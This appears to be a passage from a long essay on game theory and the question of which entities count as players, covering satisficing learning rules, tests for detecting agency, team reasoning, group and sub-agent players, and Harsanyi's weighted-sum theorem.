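Under the rule, each player remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, and is either content or discontent. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1, with 1 itself excluded. There is a small experimentation rate ε, and a constant *c* larger than the number of players. Each round works as follows:

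1. A content player repeats its benchmark action with probability 1 − εᶜ, and otherwise tries one of its other actions at random.
2. A discontent player picks any of its actions at random.
3. Each player then sees its own payoff *u*. If it was content, and its action and payoff both match the benchmark, nothing changes. Otherwise the new action and payoff become its benchmark, and it is content with probability ε¹⁻ᵘ and discontent with the remaining probability.

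With ε at 0.01, a discontent player who receives a payoff of 0.75 becomes content about 32% of the time, and one who receives 0.25 only about 3% of the time. Players who are still discontent keep acting at random, which changes the others' payoffs and soon makes them discontent too, so play settles down only when everyone is content at the same time. For two players with payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂, the chance that both become content in the same round is ε raised to the power 2 − (*u*₁ + *u*₂), which increases with the total payoff.

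Once play has settled, only a player's experiment can disturb it, and the chance of that is of the order of εᶜ for every outcome. All outcomes are therefore about equally hard to leave, so in the long run play spends most of its time at those that are easiest to enter. Marden and colleagues proved that as ε approaches 0, play concentrates on the outcomes with the highest total payoff, even if they are not Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this outcome is mutual cooperation when both players' payoffs are shifted and scaled in the same way to fit the range.

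Dividing Ann's and Bo's payoffs by 10 brings them into the required range. Convention X then gives 0.8 and 0.2, for a total of 1, and Y gives 0.3 and 0.5, for a total of 0.8. With ε at 0.01, two discontent players who happen to choose X both become content with probability 1/100. If they choose Y, the probability is about 1/250, so the rule favors X only mildly. Making X a hundred times as likely as Y requires an ε of 10⁻¹⁰, but then the chance of settling after a round at X is one in ten billion. The theorem applies in the limit as ε approaches 0, where the rule is slowest.

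The rule assigns weights to agents, even though it doesn't need a list of them. It adds up the payoffs on whatever scale we give it, so multiplying Bo's payoffs by 1.8, which keeps them below 1, makes it favour Y, just as with the simple sums. Making Bo harder to satisfy could have the same effect, because it raises Bo's welfare weight. If Bo's chance of becoming content were ε²⁽¹⁻ᵘ⁾ instead of ε¹⁻ᵘ, the calculation would count Bo's payoffs twice.

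The theorem also assumes that the players are interdependent. However we divide them into two groups, each group must be able to affect the payoff of someone in the other. The powerless jailer violates this assumption because the jailer's moods affect nobody, so the prisoners learn to cooperate as if the jailer were absent. But the jailer who gives 10⁻¹⁰ of utility to one prisoner or the other satisfies it, because a content player reacts to any change in its payoff, however small. With all three payoffs in the same unit, their total is again the same for every outcome, so the rule does not favour cooperation. The rule thus replaces a list of agents with everyone who follows the rule and can affect the others, and even a tiny influence is enough to count fully.

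The theorem holds only if everyone follows the rule, and *Pavlov Generalizes* describes what can go wrong otherwise. If ε is high, players settle easily, so a bully can get them to accept bad terms by offering nothing better. If ε is low, they are so rarely content that others have no reason to try to satisfy them and will adapt to their random behaviour instead. The theorem also requires payoffs to repeat exactly, so with noisy payoffs the players would need something like averages over batches of rounds. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, study another algorithm that uses only a player's own payoffs and learns to cooperate with copies of itself in a social dilemma without letting selfish agents exploit it.

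### Agency as successful prediction

Learning rules of this kind help only players who meet repeatedly. For a single decision, or for a modeller comparing outcomes from outside, we need a way to decide what belongs on the list of agents.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, proposed using prediction to decide whether a system is an agent. We can predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up, from what it was designed to do, or by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it should do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the last approach the intentional stance. He argues that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great detail this way really does have beliefs and desires.

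Something counts as an agent on this view only if describing it in terms of beliefs and desires predicts something we could not already predict without them. Otherwise, everything would count. Dennett's example is a lectern described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. The description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but Dennett replies that we already knew this and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The engraved rock is excluded for the same reason, since describing it as a committed cooperator predicts nothing that we could not already predict from the fact that it is a rock.

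People, animals and chess computers would therefore be on the list, but the list has no clear lower cut-off. Dennett notes that the stance works a little even for lightning, which an electrician described as looking for the best way to the ground. It works for a thermostat too, but leaves unclear which desires to attribute to it, because the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. This is a problem here because a player needs a utility function as well as a place on the list. Even for people, Dennett allows that two different accounts of someone's beliefs and desires may predict equally well, with no fact about which is right.

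Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, formalised the stance. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal. They give the two hypotheses equal prior probability and use Bayes' rule to compare how well each explains the observed behaviour.

In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be a device, which reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move, or an agent, which heads for one of the balloons with occasional mistakes. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were over 900 to one in favour of an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it headed for one balloon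 and then turned towards another, it was almost certainly an agent if the model allowed agents to change goals, but a device was the better explanation if the model did not.

Whether something is judged an agent or a device depends on which goals the modeller includes. A triangle that followed the walls was judged a device, but the only goals in the model were the four balloons, so avoiding walls could not count as a goal. The judgement also depends on the prior. Under one standard prior, based on program length, a device can contain an interpreter for running any agent, which limits how much worse the device description can be than the agent description. Taking computing time into account reduces this problem but can make everything look like an agent, because the time an agent spends planning isn't counted. Orseau and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for agents to compensate. They present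 the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge, so two careful observers may produce different lists of agents.

### What it would do in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper argues against tests that consider only what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock looks very good at stopping water, but it isn't an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

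The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on a strip of ice. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left only 30%, so the mouse goes right. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left.

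Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. We change how each variable responds to its causes and see which other variables then respond differently. The pattern of responses shows which variables are decisions and which are the utilities those decisions serve. The procedure needs no prior list of agents or goals.

A thermostat by itself fails the test, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Similarly, if the engraved rock's carver wrote "I cooperate" to win cooperation, and would have written something else had that worked better, then the rock and the carver together count as an agent. Anyone deciding how to treat the rock would therefore have to know where it came from.

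The procedure gives poor results in some cases that matter for cooperation. When a human and a robot share a utility function, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. It can also miss an agent. In one example, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's utility, and the first agent's own utility depends on what the second does. The procedure classifies the first agent's decision as chance and so leaves that agent off the list. A theory of cooperation should include such an agent, because it can gain only by helping others and being helped in return.

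The result also depends on which variables the modeller starts with. If the model omits the variable an agent cares about, the procedure labels that variable's immediate causes as the utility instead. A coarser set of variables can also merge two agents into one, which matters when groups can be players.

### Fact or choice of frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that all such tests have this kind of dependence. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. We cannot check any of these four conditions, they argue, without first making a choice that the system does not make for us:

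- **The boundary.** If a person is holding a stick, the stick may belong to the agent or to its surroundings, depending on the activity.
- **The source of action.** Here they rely on Kenton and colleagues' point that the answer depends on the choice of variables.
- **The goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Every system's behaviour is also optimal for a utility function that is zero everywhere.
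- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

On this view, there is no list of players until someone chooses a frame, which is a set of such commitments. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. A test can require a choice even when some choices are better than others, as Dennett's reply about the lectern shows. Abel and colleagues offer no formal proof and leave open how to select a frame, though they mention predictive power as a possible criterion.

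In our setting, listing a rock as an agent is harmless if we give it the zero utility function, or any other constant one, because it then never blocks a Pareto improvement and adds the same amount to the total utility of every outcome. If we instead give it higher utility for staying where it is, it blocks every plan that would move it. Listing too many things as agents therefore does no harm as long as their utility functions are right, but behaviour alone does not determine those functions.

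Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They propose a necessary condition based on how a system processes information. Some systems only react to inputs. Others have a memory but process information by fixed rules. Only systems whose rules change as a result of their own activity can be agents, and even they need not be. Thermostats fail this condition, but it is unclear which of the first two kinds they are. The paper classes classical on/off thermostats as purely reactive and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also simply switch on and off, as systems with memory. The class seems to depend on how one describes the device, which is the sort of dependence Kagan and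 colleagues wanted to avoid.

The tests differ most clearly on a trained neural network that no longer learns. Orseau and colleagues suggest that the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is best described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. Kenton and colleagues would generally count such a network as an agent only together with the process that trained it. Kagan and colleagues' condition would exclude it, since its rules no longer change. All three groups could agree on everything the network does and would do, yet differ on which of those facts should make it an agent, which is a modelling choice. Once a modeller has fixed the test, the variables and the cut-off, whether a system passes is a matter of fact.

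These tests also look for behaviour, actual or hypothetical, so there is nothing to test in a jailer who can do nothing. We could ask what the jailer would do if given a choice. Kagan and colleagues reason this way about the brain, whose capacity for agency does not shrink when the body cannot carry out its intentions. But the jailer would then count as an agent again, which would bring back the problem that every outcome is Pareto optimal.

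*Agency in Physics* (2020) takes the idea of a modelling choice furthest, describing an agent as the system whose physical links a given account leaves out. If someone compresses a gas with a piston, a physicist can treat the push as a free choice and leave out its causes, even though wind pressing on the gas could compress it in the same way. A payoff table also leaves out these links when it presents each move as open. Programs that read each other's code have to include them, because each one's cooperation depends on predicting the other's move from its causes.

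If anything predictable counted as a rock, observers with different amounts of computing power would list different things as agents. Dennett discusses an example that goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians with perfect physics can predict a stockbroker's every movement without attributing beliefs to the broker. A Martian that treated everything predictable as a rock would leave all humans off its list, while humans would list both themselves and the Martians. In Dennett's view, the Martians would be missing something real. Countless different finger movements and sounds could have placed the same order for 500 shares, with the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires shows what they have in common. Anyone can find that pattern, however much they can compute, so by Dennett's criterion the Martians have as much reason as we do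 to list the broker.

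## Groups and parts as players

A stockbroker who orders 500 shares may be acting for a pension fund, in which case the fund's goals predict the order just as well as the broker's own. Both are agents by Dennett's test, but there is only one order, so anyone modeling the market has to decide whether to list the broker, the fund or both as players. The same problem arises within the broker, who may want one thing in the morning and another at night.

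### Two players with the same aim

In the game of Hi-Lo, two players who cannot communicate each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Unlike Ann and Bo, these players have no conflict, because both do best when both choose High. That outcome passes the Pareto test and has the highest total whatever the welfare weights. But both choosing Low is also a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1.

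Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, explain why standard game theory gives perfectly rational players no reason to choose High. High is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other will choose it with a probability above 1/3. Knowing that the other player is rational doesn't help, because a rational player's choice depends on what they expect the first player to do, so the reasoning is circular. People do not find the game hard, though. Gold and Sugden cite an experiment in which 56 students played one version where High paid ten times as much as Low and another where the ratio was only 10 to 9. In each version, 54 of them chose High.

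*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reviews several attempts to break the circle. A player who knows nothing about the other might assign a probability of one half to each of the other's choices, which makes High worth 1 on average and Low worth 1/2. But the other player can follow the same argument and will then choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumed probability of one half. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a rule that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. They regarded it as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later dropped it.

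Making the players care about each other does not help either. The two payoffs are always equal, so replacing each player's utility with a weighted average of them leaves the game unchanged. In Hi-Lo, therefore, the welfare weights make no difference, but it matters a great deal whether the model contains two agents or one.

### Asking what "we" should do

Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and others developed theories of team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". Gold and Sugden set out the reasoning as an argument with four premises:

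1. I am a member of a certain group.
2. Every member identifies with the group, meaning that each thinks of it as a single agent with a single aim.
3. Every member wants a certain payoff function for the group to be as high as possible.
4. One combination of actions, and no other, achieves this.

The last three must be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The conclusion is that I should do my part of the best combination. In Hi-Lo, both players therefore choose High without having to predict what the other will do. For a group with one member, the argument describes ordinary individual choice, so team reasoning includes the standard theory as a special case.

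The third premise again requires welfare weights. Even if Ann and Bo both identify with their pair, they still need a payoff function for it, and the weight that function gives Bo determines whether both pick X or both pick Y. If the function ranks X and Y equally, the fourth premise fails and the argument gives no answer. Gold (2014) points out in *Team reasoning and cooperation* that the basic idea of team reasoning doesn't constrain what the group aims at.

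Gold and Colman argue that the Prisoner's Dilemma also requires a change of agent, because equal concern for both players turns it into a Hi-Lo game. This is true of some dilemmas, but not of the one they use. In their example, each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who weights both payoffs equally values the lopsided outcome at their average, 2.5, so cooperating is best whatever the other does. With equal weights, mutual defection stays an equilibrium only if a player who switches to cooperating loses at least as much as the other gains.

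### What decides which "we" is in force

Bacharach's answer is psychological. A player reasons as part of a team if the concept "we" is in the player's frame, the set of concepts the player uses to think about the situation. Games in which some equilibrium is worse for everyone than another possible outcome tend to prompt this frame. Players don't choose their frames, because they can't compare frames without already using one.

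Sugden treats team reasoning as a commitment that a person can choose whether to make. Gold and Sugden compare it to a treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it. People who endorse team reasoning do their part only if they have reason to believe that the other members will too.

The two theories disagree about a prisoner who identifies with the pair but expects the other to defect. In our version of the game, cooperating always adds 1 to the pair's total. If the pair's aim is the highest total, Bacharach's team reasoner cooperates even when certain that the other will defect, and ends up with −1. Sugden's team reasoner would not cooperate, because Sugden thinks the point of joining a team is to benefit every member. In later work he asks only that each member do better than they could guarantee on their own. Gold and Colman note that this condition no longer picks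 out only High. Both players choosing Low also meets it, because each gets 1, and the most a player can guarantee alone is 2/3, by choosing High a third of the time.

Other authors use morality or promises to settle which group should act. Under Donald Regan's cooperative utilitarianism, everyone should work with whoever else is cooperating to bring about the best consequences overall, so the group could include all of humanity. For Margaret Gilbert, people form a group by publicly expressing a commitment to it. Susan Hurley hoped a theory of rational choice would itself determine which unit should act. Gold and Colman doubt it can, because reasoning about how to achieve an aim presupposes an agent who has the aim. Judging the possible units by each individual's aims would already favour individuals, and judging them from a neutral standpoint would require a moral theory.

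Brown (2019), in *An intersubjective model of agency for game theory*, offers a rival account without a group agent. The two players each maximize their own payoff, but they think about the game as a problem for "each of us". Each player assigns probabilities to the other's choices, guesses what probabilities the other assigns to theirs, and combines the two. Brown derives High as the only rational choice in Hi-Lo, and cooperation as a possible rational choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This requires an unusual notion of probability, in which the probability a player assigns to the other's choosing High is not a degree of belief that the other will choose it.

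### Not knowing which groups exist

Outsiders often cannot tell whether two people will act together. A shopkeeper, for example, may suspect that two competitors have secretly agreed on prices. The economist Jonathan Newton's concept of agency equilibrium covers such cases. Chance first determines a state of the world, which fixes the payoffs and divides the individuals into agents. Each agent is either one person or a group that acts as one. In each state, everyone belongs to exactly one agent and knows which one. Each agent has its own payoff function, which for a lone individual is that person's own. The members of a group pool what they know.

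A combination of strategies is an agency equilibrium if, in every state, no agent that exists in that state can raise its expected payoff by changing its own strategy. If nobody ever joins a group, this is the ordinary equilibrium concept for players who are uncertain about the game. Newton proved that if the numbers of individuals, actions and states are finite, an agency equilibrium exists, though the agents may have to randomize. The proof constructs a larger game with a separate player for each agent and each thing that agent might know, and applies Nash's theorem.

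In one of Newton's examples, three people play a version of Hi-Lo. Anyone who matches at least one other person gets 2 for High or 1 for Low, and anyone who matches nobody gets 0. Suppose each of the three possible pairs forms with probability 1/4, and everyone acts alone with probability 1/4. A pair always chooses High, whatever weights it gives its members. For someone who is alone, the other two are equally likely to have paired up or not. High is then worth at least 1 on average, because it gives 2 if the others are a pair. Low is worth at most 1/2, because it gives nothing if they are a pair and at most 1 if they are not. Everyone therefore chooses High, even when no pair has formed. The same holds whenever each pair's probability is above 1/5. At or below that, people who are alone may all choose Low in equilibrium. In another example, even a tiny chance that some players will act as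 one changes what everyone does.

When a group's members have conflicting interests, the question of how to weight those interests arises again. Newton also defines Pareto agency equilibrium, in which a group changes its strategy only if some member gains and none loses. Under this concept, a pair in a Prisoner's Dilemma could settle on any Pareto optimal outcome. But Newton also proves that every Pareto agency equilibrium is an agency equilibrium for some set of welfare weights, which may differ from state to state. Leaving weights out of the definition therefore doesn't settle the choices that weights would have settled.

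### One person as several players

Game theorists also divide individuals. In Selten's agent form, each point where a player might have to decide becomes a separate player with the original player's payoffs. Situations that the original player cannot tell apart count as the same point.

Suppose Ann plays Hi-Lo with herself. She chooses High or Low in the morning and again in the evening, and gets 2 if both choices are High, 1 if both are Low and 0 otherwise. As a single player, she should choose High twice.

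If Ann remembers her morning choice, the agent form has three players: Ann in the morning, Ann in the evening after High, and Ann in the evening after Low. Suppose all three choose Low. Morning Ann cannot gain by switching to High, because evening Ann would still choose Low. The Ann who would decide after High never gets to act, so she loses nothing by planning to choose Low. This is a Nash equilibrium of the agent form but not of the original game, where Ann can change both choices together.

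The extra equilibrium disappears if we require every choice to be the best one at the point where it would arise, because after High in the morning, High is better in the evening. More generally, as long as players remember everything they have known and done, splitting them doesn't change which equilibria meet this requirement.

If Ann forgets the morning's choice, the split matters even with this requirement, because her two selves then face the original Hi-Lo game, where both choosing Low is an equilibrium. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) develops four equilibrium concepts for forgetful players that build on this idea of several selves. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium of each kind, which was not true of earlier versions.

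The split can also matter if players occasionally make mistakes. Selten's perfect equilibrium uses the agent form, so Ann guards against her own future mistakes as well as other people's, while in quasi-perfect equilibrium she guards only against other people's. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, give a game in which no combination of strategies is both perfect and quasi-perfect.

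Gold and Colman question whether individuals are special by considering a person as a series of selves at different moments. If the proper unit of agency were whatever makes the choice, it would be the self at a single moment. Most people think the whole person matters more than the momentary self, so making the choice cannot be what gives individuals priority over groups. Team reasoning also works between a person's selves at different moments. If morning Ann and evening Ann each ask what they should do together, both will choose High.

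### What makes a group one agent

Shared preferences are neither sufficient nor necessary for a group to count as one agent. The players in Hi-Lo have identical preferences and can still end up at Low, which a single agent choosing for both would never do. Kenton and colleagues' procedure, which merges a human and a robot with the same utility function into one agent, does not account for this risk. Partners in a firm, meanwhile, can decide together even though they want different things from it.

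Players who share a decision procedure will choose alike in the same situation. Two identical programs playing Hi-Lo always match, though they might both choose Low. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that different people may use copies of the same software to act for them. The copies behave like one agent but serve different interests, so we can't tell from the shared procedure how to weigh those interests.

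Newton lets a group use everything any member knows, but notes that the theory would also work if the group could use only what every member knows. How much information the members share therefore affects what a group can do more than whether it counts as a group.

Enforceable agreements allow joint action without any of these. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that cooperative game theory, which studies coalitions, assumes that coalitions can enforce their agreements. If Ann and Bo sign a binding contract to use X, they act as one agent in choosing a file format but remain two agents in everything else. They must still choose between X and Y before they sign, which was their original problem.

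Without enforcement, an agreement may be worthless even if keeping it would be an equilibrium. Gold and Colman describe Robert Aumann's example of two hunters who get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, that hunter gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Whatever a hunter plans to do, he wants the other to hunt the stag, so the other can learn nothing about his plans from his promise to hunt it. In Hi-Lo a promise is more informative, because a player who plans to choose Low wants the other to choose Low too.

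The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a more demanding standard for group agents. Gold and Sugden explain that for Pettit and the philosopher Carol Rovane, an agent is anything that can form states such as beliefs and judgements and take steps to keep them consistent. Two strangers who push a car together don't meet this standard, even if they use team reasoning.

Groups can find consistency hard to achieve. Suppose a committee will fund a project if it is both useful and affordable, and otherwise not:

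| | Useful? | Affordable? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Member 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Member 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgements are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No rule always gives consistent and complete judgements if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views, treats all members alike, and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' views on that question. To be consistent, the committee may have to adopt a judgement that most of its members reject, such as that this project should be funded.

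A group agent's aims may therefore differ from those of its members. Newton's definition allows a group to have a higher payoff from an outcome that every member ranks lower. If a modeller lists such a group alongside its members, the group can block a change that all of them would welcome, as the jailer could. If the group's aims match those of its members, listing both counts the same interests twice in any sum.

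### Agents as coalitions

The researcher Richard Ngo has proposed thinking of every agent as a coalition of sub-agents that compete and cooperate, a view he calls coalitional agency. On this view, each sub-agent consists of smaller ones, and the same theory should apply to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. Ngo presents it as a sketch rather than a finished theory.

It is partly a response to the standard account of mergers, on which utility maximizers that merge into one agent should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose two agents each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If the merged agent gives one more weight, that one gets all the cake. If it weights them equally, it doesn't care who gets the cake, and the smallest incentive could sway it. No choice of weights makes it prefer an even split. Each agent also has a reason to misreport its utilities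 before the merger, and whoever loses out has a reason to break the deal afterwards.

Ngo suggests that agents should instead agree on a procedure that gives each of them a reason to cooperate honestly. For example, one agent could cut the cake and the other choose a piece. (Even this procedure is not fully strategy-proof, because a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can exploit them.) Within a single agent, Ngo imagines prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to select actions and votes to settle values. He conjectures that bargaining between utility maximizers would often lead to a similar arrangement.

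Commenters defended the weighted sum. One replied that agents who value cake in proportion to its amount should be happy with a gamble. If the merged agent gives all the cake to whichever of them is easier to supply, each may have a half chance of getting more than twice as much cake as under an even split, which is more cake on average. If they value each extra slice less than the one before, a weighted sum already favours splitting the cake.

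Another commenter argued that a merger should put the parties on the Pareto frontier, since otherwise another merger would be better for both. Every point on the frontier has the highest weighted sum for some weights, but on a straight stretch many points tie, and the parties need a coin toss to choose among them. Ann and Bo are on such a stretch, where all the points tie when Bo's weight is 5/3.

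Both objections hold if the parties know each other's utilities and will keep the agreement. Ngo answered the objection about gambles that agents would exaggerate how much it takes to supply them, and would abandon the deal once they learned they would get no more cake. These are reasons to care about how a merged agent makes its decisions, not just which outcomes it ranks highest. A third commenter thought that agents need not consist of coalitions, because a single agent could choose to listen to others and act as their coalition would want. Coalitional agency makes it harder for a modeller to decide who the players are, because if every agent consists of smaller agents, there is no natural level at which to stop dividing them.

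### Boundaries that someone designs

A modeller of people can at least start from separate bodies. *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) argues that designers of artificial systems have to decide where one agent ends and another begins. In its example, self-driving cars that receive the same software updates and learn from one another's data look more like parts of one system than like separate agents. But an owner may expect her car to put her safety first and keep her location private. If cars don't do this, fewer people may buy them, which could leave everyone worse off if the cars are safer than human drivers. Even a designer who cares only about overall welfare may therefore have reason to give each owner a separate agent.

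The boundary between agents can differ by purpose. Conitzer notes that cars could share all their data but make selfish decisions, or make altruistic decisions but share little data. Designers can also choose what a system remembers. If they clear its memory before each new user, we may think of it as several agents in succession, much like the forgetful Ann.

Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, treats the number of agents, and what each one controls, as part of an optimization problem. The designer starts with a utility function for the whole system and looks for a set of agents who will maximize it by pursuing their own utilities. Wolpert reports that in many experiments, the system did far better, sometimes by orders of magnitude, when agents were given utility functions other than the system's own. The designer can compare different boundaries between agents because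 the system's aim is fixed in advance, but Ann and Bo have no such aim to appeal to, since whose utility counts is part of what they need to settle.

A poorly chosen boundary can lead to a bad outcome. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two AI agents each provide one part of a service, at a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent's utility is the quality of the service plus any bonus it receives. The agent that chose the lower quality gets a bonus of 4, and the two split it if they chose the same quality. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But if one drops to 6, it gets 10, and undercutting the other agent raises utility at every level above 0, so in the only equilibrium both choose 0 and get 2 each. A single agent that controlled both parts and maximized the sum of the two utilities would choose 7 for both.

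## Weighted sums and the problem of a common scale

An agent that acts for several people has to turn their utilities into a single ranking of outcomes. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, given three premises many people find hard to reject, this ranking must follow a weighted sum of the utilities. The premises therefore rule out alternatives such as multiplying the utilities or looking only at whoever is worst off.

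### Harsanyi's theorem

The premises, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present them, are:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility.
2. The overall ranking, which says which gambles are better all things considered, also follows the expected value of some utility function.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

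It follows that the overall ranking orders gambles by a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights.

The proof is short if we assume that people's outcomes can be combined freely. Ann's and Bo's utilities each run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Let *V*(*a*, *b*) be the overall value of an outcome that gives Ann *a* and Bo *b*, with *V*(0, 0) = 0. We compare two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann *a* and Bo *b*, and tails gives both 0. In the second, heads gives Ann *a* and Bo 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bo *b*. In both gambles Ann has a half chance of *a* and Bo has a half chance of *b*, so both people are indifferent between the gambles, and by the third premise the gambles are equally good overall. By the second premise, a gamble's value is the average of the values of its outcomes. Therefore *V*(*a*, *b*) = *V*(*a*, 0) + *V*(0,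 *b*).

Next, hold Bo at 0. Ann is indifferent between *a* for certain and a gamble that gives her best outcome with probability *a* and her worst otherwise, so *V*(*a*, 0) = *a* · *V*(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bo, which gives

*V*(*a*, *b*) = *V*(1, 0) · *a* + *V*(0, 1) · *b*.

Ann's weight is *V*(1, 0), the overall value of the outcome where Ann gets her best and Bo his worst. The proof takes this number from an existing overall ranking, and the premises don't determine what it should be.

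Critics can also resist the argument at the comparison of the two coin gambles. In the first gamble Ann and Bo win or lose together, while in the second one of them always ends up with nothing. Anyone who thinks the first gamble is better has to give up a premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention critics who accept the third premise only for outcomes that are certain, and others, such as the economist Peter Diamond, who deny that the overall ranking should follow expected utility. The second premise implies that if X and Y are equally good overall, tossing a fair coin between them is no better than imposing X, but Diamond thought the coin toss was fairer.

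*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) uses a version that does not require outcomes to combine freely. It requires only that, for each person, there is a pair of gambles such that everyone else is indifferent between them and that person is not. Ann and Bo's game meets this condition. For example, Bo is indifferent between X for certain and a gamble with a 2/5 chance of Y and a 3/5 chance of a mismatch, but Ann's expected utility is 8 from the first and 1.2 from the second. Once we fix the utility functions, each overall ranking that satisfies the premises corresponds to exactly one ratio of weights.

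### Weights as slopes

If we plot Ann's utility on the horizontal axis and Bo's on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with a slope of minus Ann's weight divided by Bo's. To find the highest sum, we slide the line up and to the right until any further move would take it out of the feasible set. If both weights are positive, the last point it touches is Pareto optimal, because any Pareto improvement would lie beyond the line.

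The reverse also holds if the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. At each point of the Pareto frontier we can then draw a line that touches the set without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives weights for which the point has the highest weighted sum. At the ends of the frontier, one weight may have to be zero. A shared coin makes the set convex, because it lets Ann and Bo reach any average of two outcomes. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves the same for complete plans of action when the players can randomize between plans.

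Without a coin, some Pareto optimal outcomes may not have the highest weighted sum for any weights. Suppose a third convention, W, pays Ann 4 and Bo 3. W is Pareto optimal if they have no coin, since Bo prefers it to X and Ann prefers it to Y. But W's weighted sum is at least as high as X's only if Bo's weight is at least four times Ann's, and at least as high as Y's only if Ann's weight is at least twice Bo's, and no weights meet both conditions. With a coin, they can choose X one time in five and Y otherwise, which gives Ann an average of 4 and Bo 4.4, a Pareto improvement on W.

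So when the set is convex, Harsanyi's theorem excludes no outcome that the Pareto test allows. People who favour X and people who favour Y can each find weights that support their choice.

The frontier between X and Y is straight, so weights of 3 for Ann and 5 for Bo give every point on it the same total, 34, and don't single out any of them. Any other weights select X or Y. No weights make a fair coin better than both conventions, so someone who thinks the fair coin is the right answer cannot express that view as a weighted sum.

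### Why cooperators need the same weights

On a curved frontier, weights are more informative, and it matters that everyone uses the same ones. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies agents who cannot communicate but whose choices are evidence about one another's. He assumes that utilities are additively separable, so what each agent's action adds to anyone's utility does not depend on what the others do.

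In one of his examples, recast here with Ann and Bo, Ann has 10 units of a resource and Bo has 5, and each divides their units between Ann's projects and Bo's. Every unit spent on Ann's projects gives her 1 unit of utility. Bo's projects have diminishing returns, so an agent who spends *x* on them gives him √(2*x*). If each spends everything on their own projects, Ann gets 10 and Bo gets √10, about 3.2.

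Suppose instead that both maximize Ann's utility plus *λ* times Bo's. Each then spends *λ*²/2 on Bo's projects, and Bo gets *λ* from each agent. If both use *λ* = 2, each spends 2 units on Bo's projects, so Ann gets 11 and Bo gets 4. Now let Ann use *λ* = 1 and Bo use *λ* = 3. Ann spends 0.5 on Bo's projects and Bo spends 4.5. Bo still gets 4, but Ann gets 10 instead of 11 because they disagree about the weights.

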